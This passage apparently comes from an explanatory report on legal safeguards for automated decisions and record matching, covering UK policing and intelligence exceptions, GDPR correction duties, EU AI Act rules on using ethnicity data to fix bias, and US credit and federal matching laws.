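Police and intelligence services have looser rules. Police can withhold the safeguards to protect an investigation or national security, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision doesn't count as entirely automated if a person had the opportunity to change it, even if nobody used that opportunity.

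The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still generally prohibits significant decisions made by software alone, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Both the GDPR and Britain's version require personal data to be accurate and let people have errors corrected. An organisation that corrects an error must also pass the correction on to everyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

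That month, amendments to the EU's AI Act took effect that let developers and users of any AI system process ethnicity data to find and correct bias. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Commission had proposed allowing this where "necessary", but legislators restored the stricter test of "strictly necessary". The EU's data protection authorities had asked for the stricter test in January, according to the National Law Review.

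The conditions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* suit an audit better than everyday matching. An organisation must show that synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't work, withhold the ethnicity data from other parties, and delete it once it has corrected the bias. A matcher that needed each person's ethnicity for every decision could hardly delete the data. The ban on sharing could also hinder audits where one body holds the names and another holds the ethnicity data. The article permits bias audits but doesn't require them.

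The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems include examining data for bias. They will apply to areas such as migration, asylum and border control from 2 December 2027, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. They may not apply to the simplest matchers, because the Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules people wrote.

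In the United States, legal duties depend on who does the matching and why. Credit agencies must meet the Fair Credit Reporting Act's accuracy rule and generally investigate a dispute within 30 days. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 covers many comparisons of federal records that agencies use to check eligibility for benefits. Before an agency cuts or refuses a benefit because of such a match, it must normally verify the information independently, notify the person and give them 30 days to respond, unless another rule sets a different period. Telangana's families had no such protection when the software linked them to other people's cars. The 1988 Act doesn't cover a bank that checks its own customers against a sanctions list.
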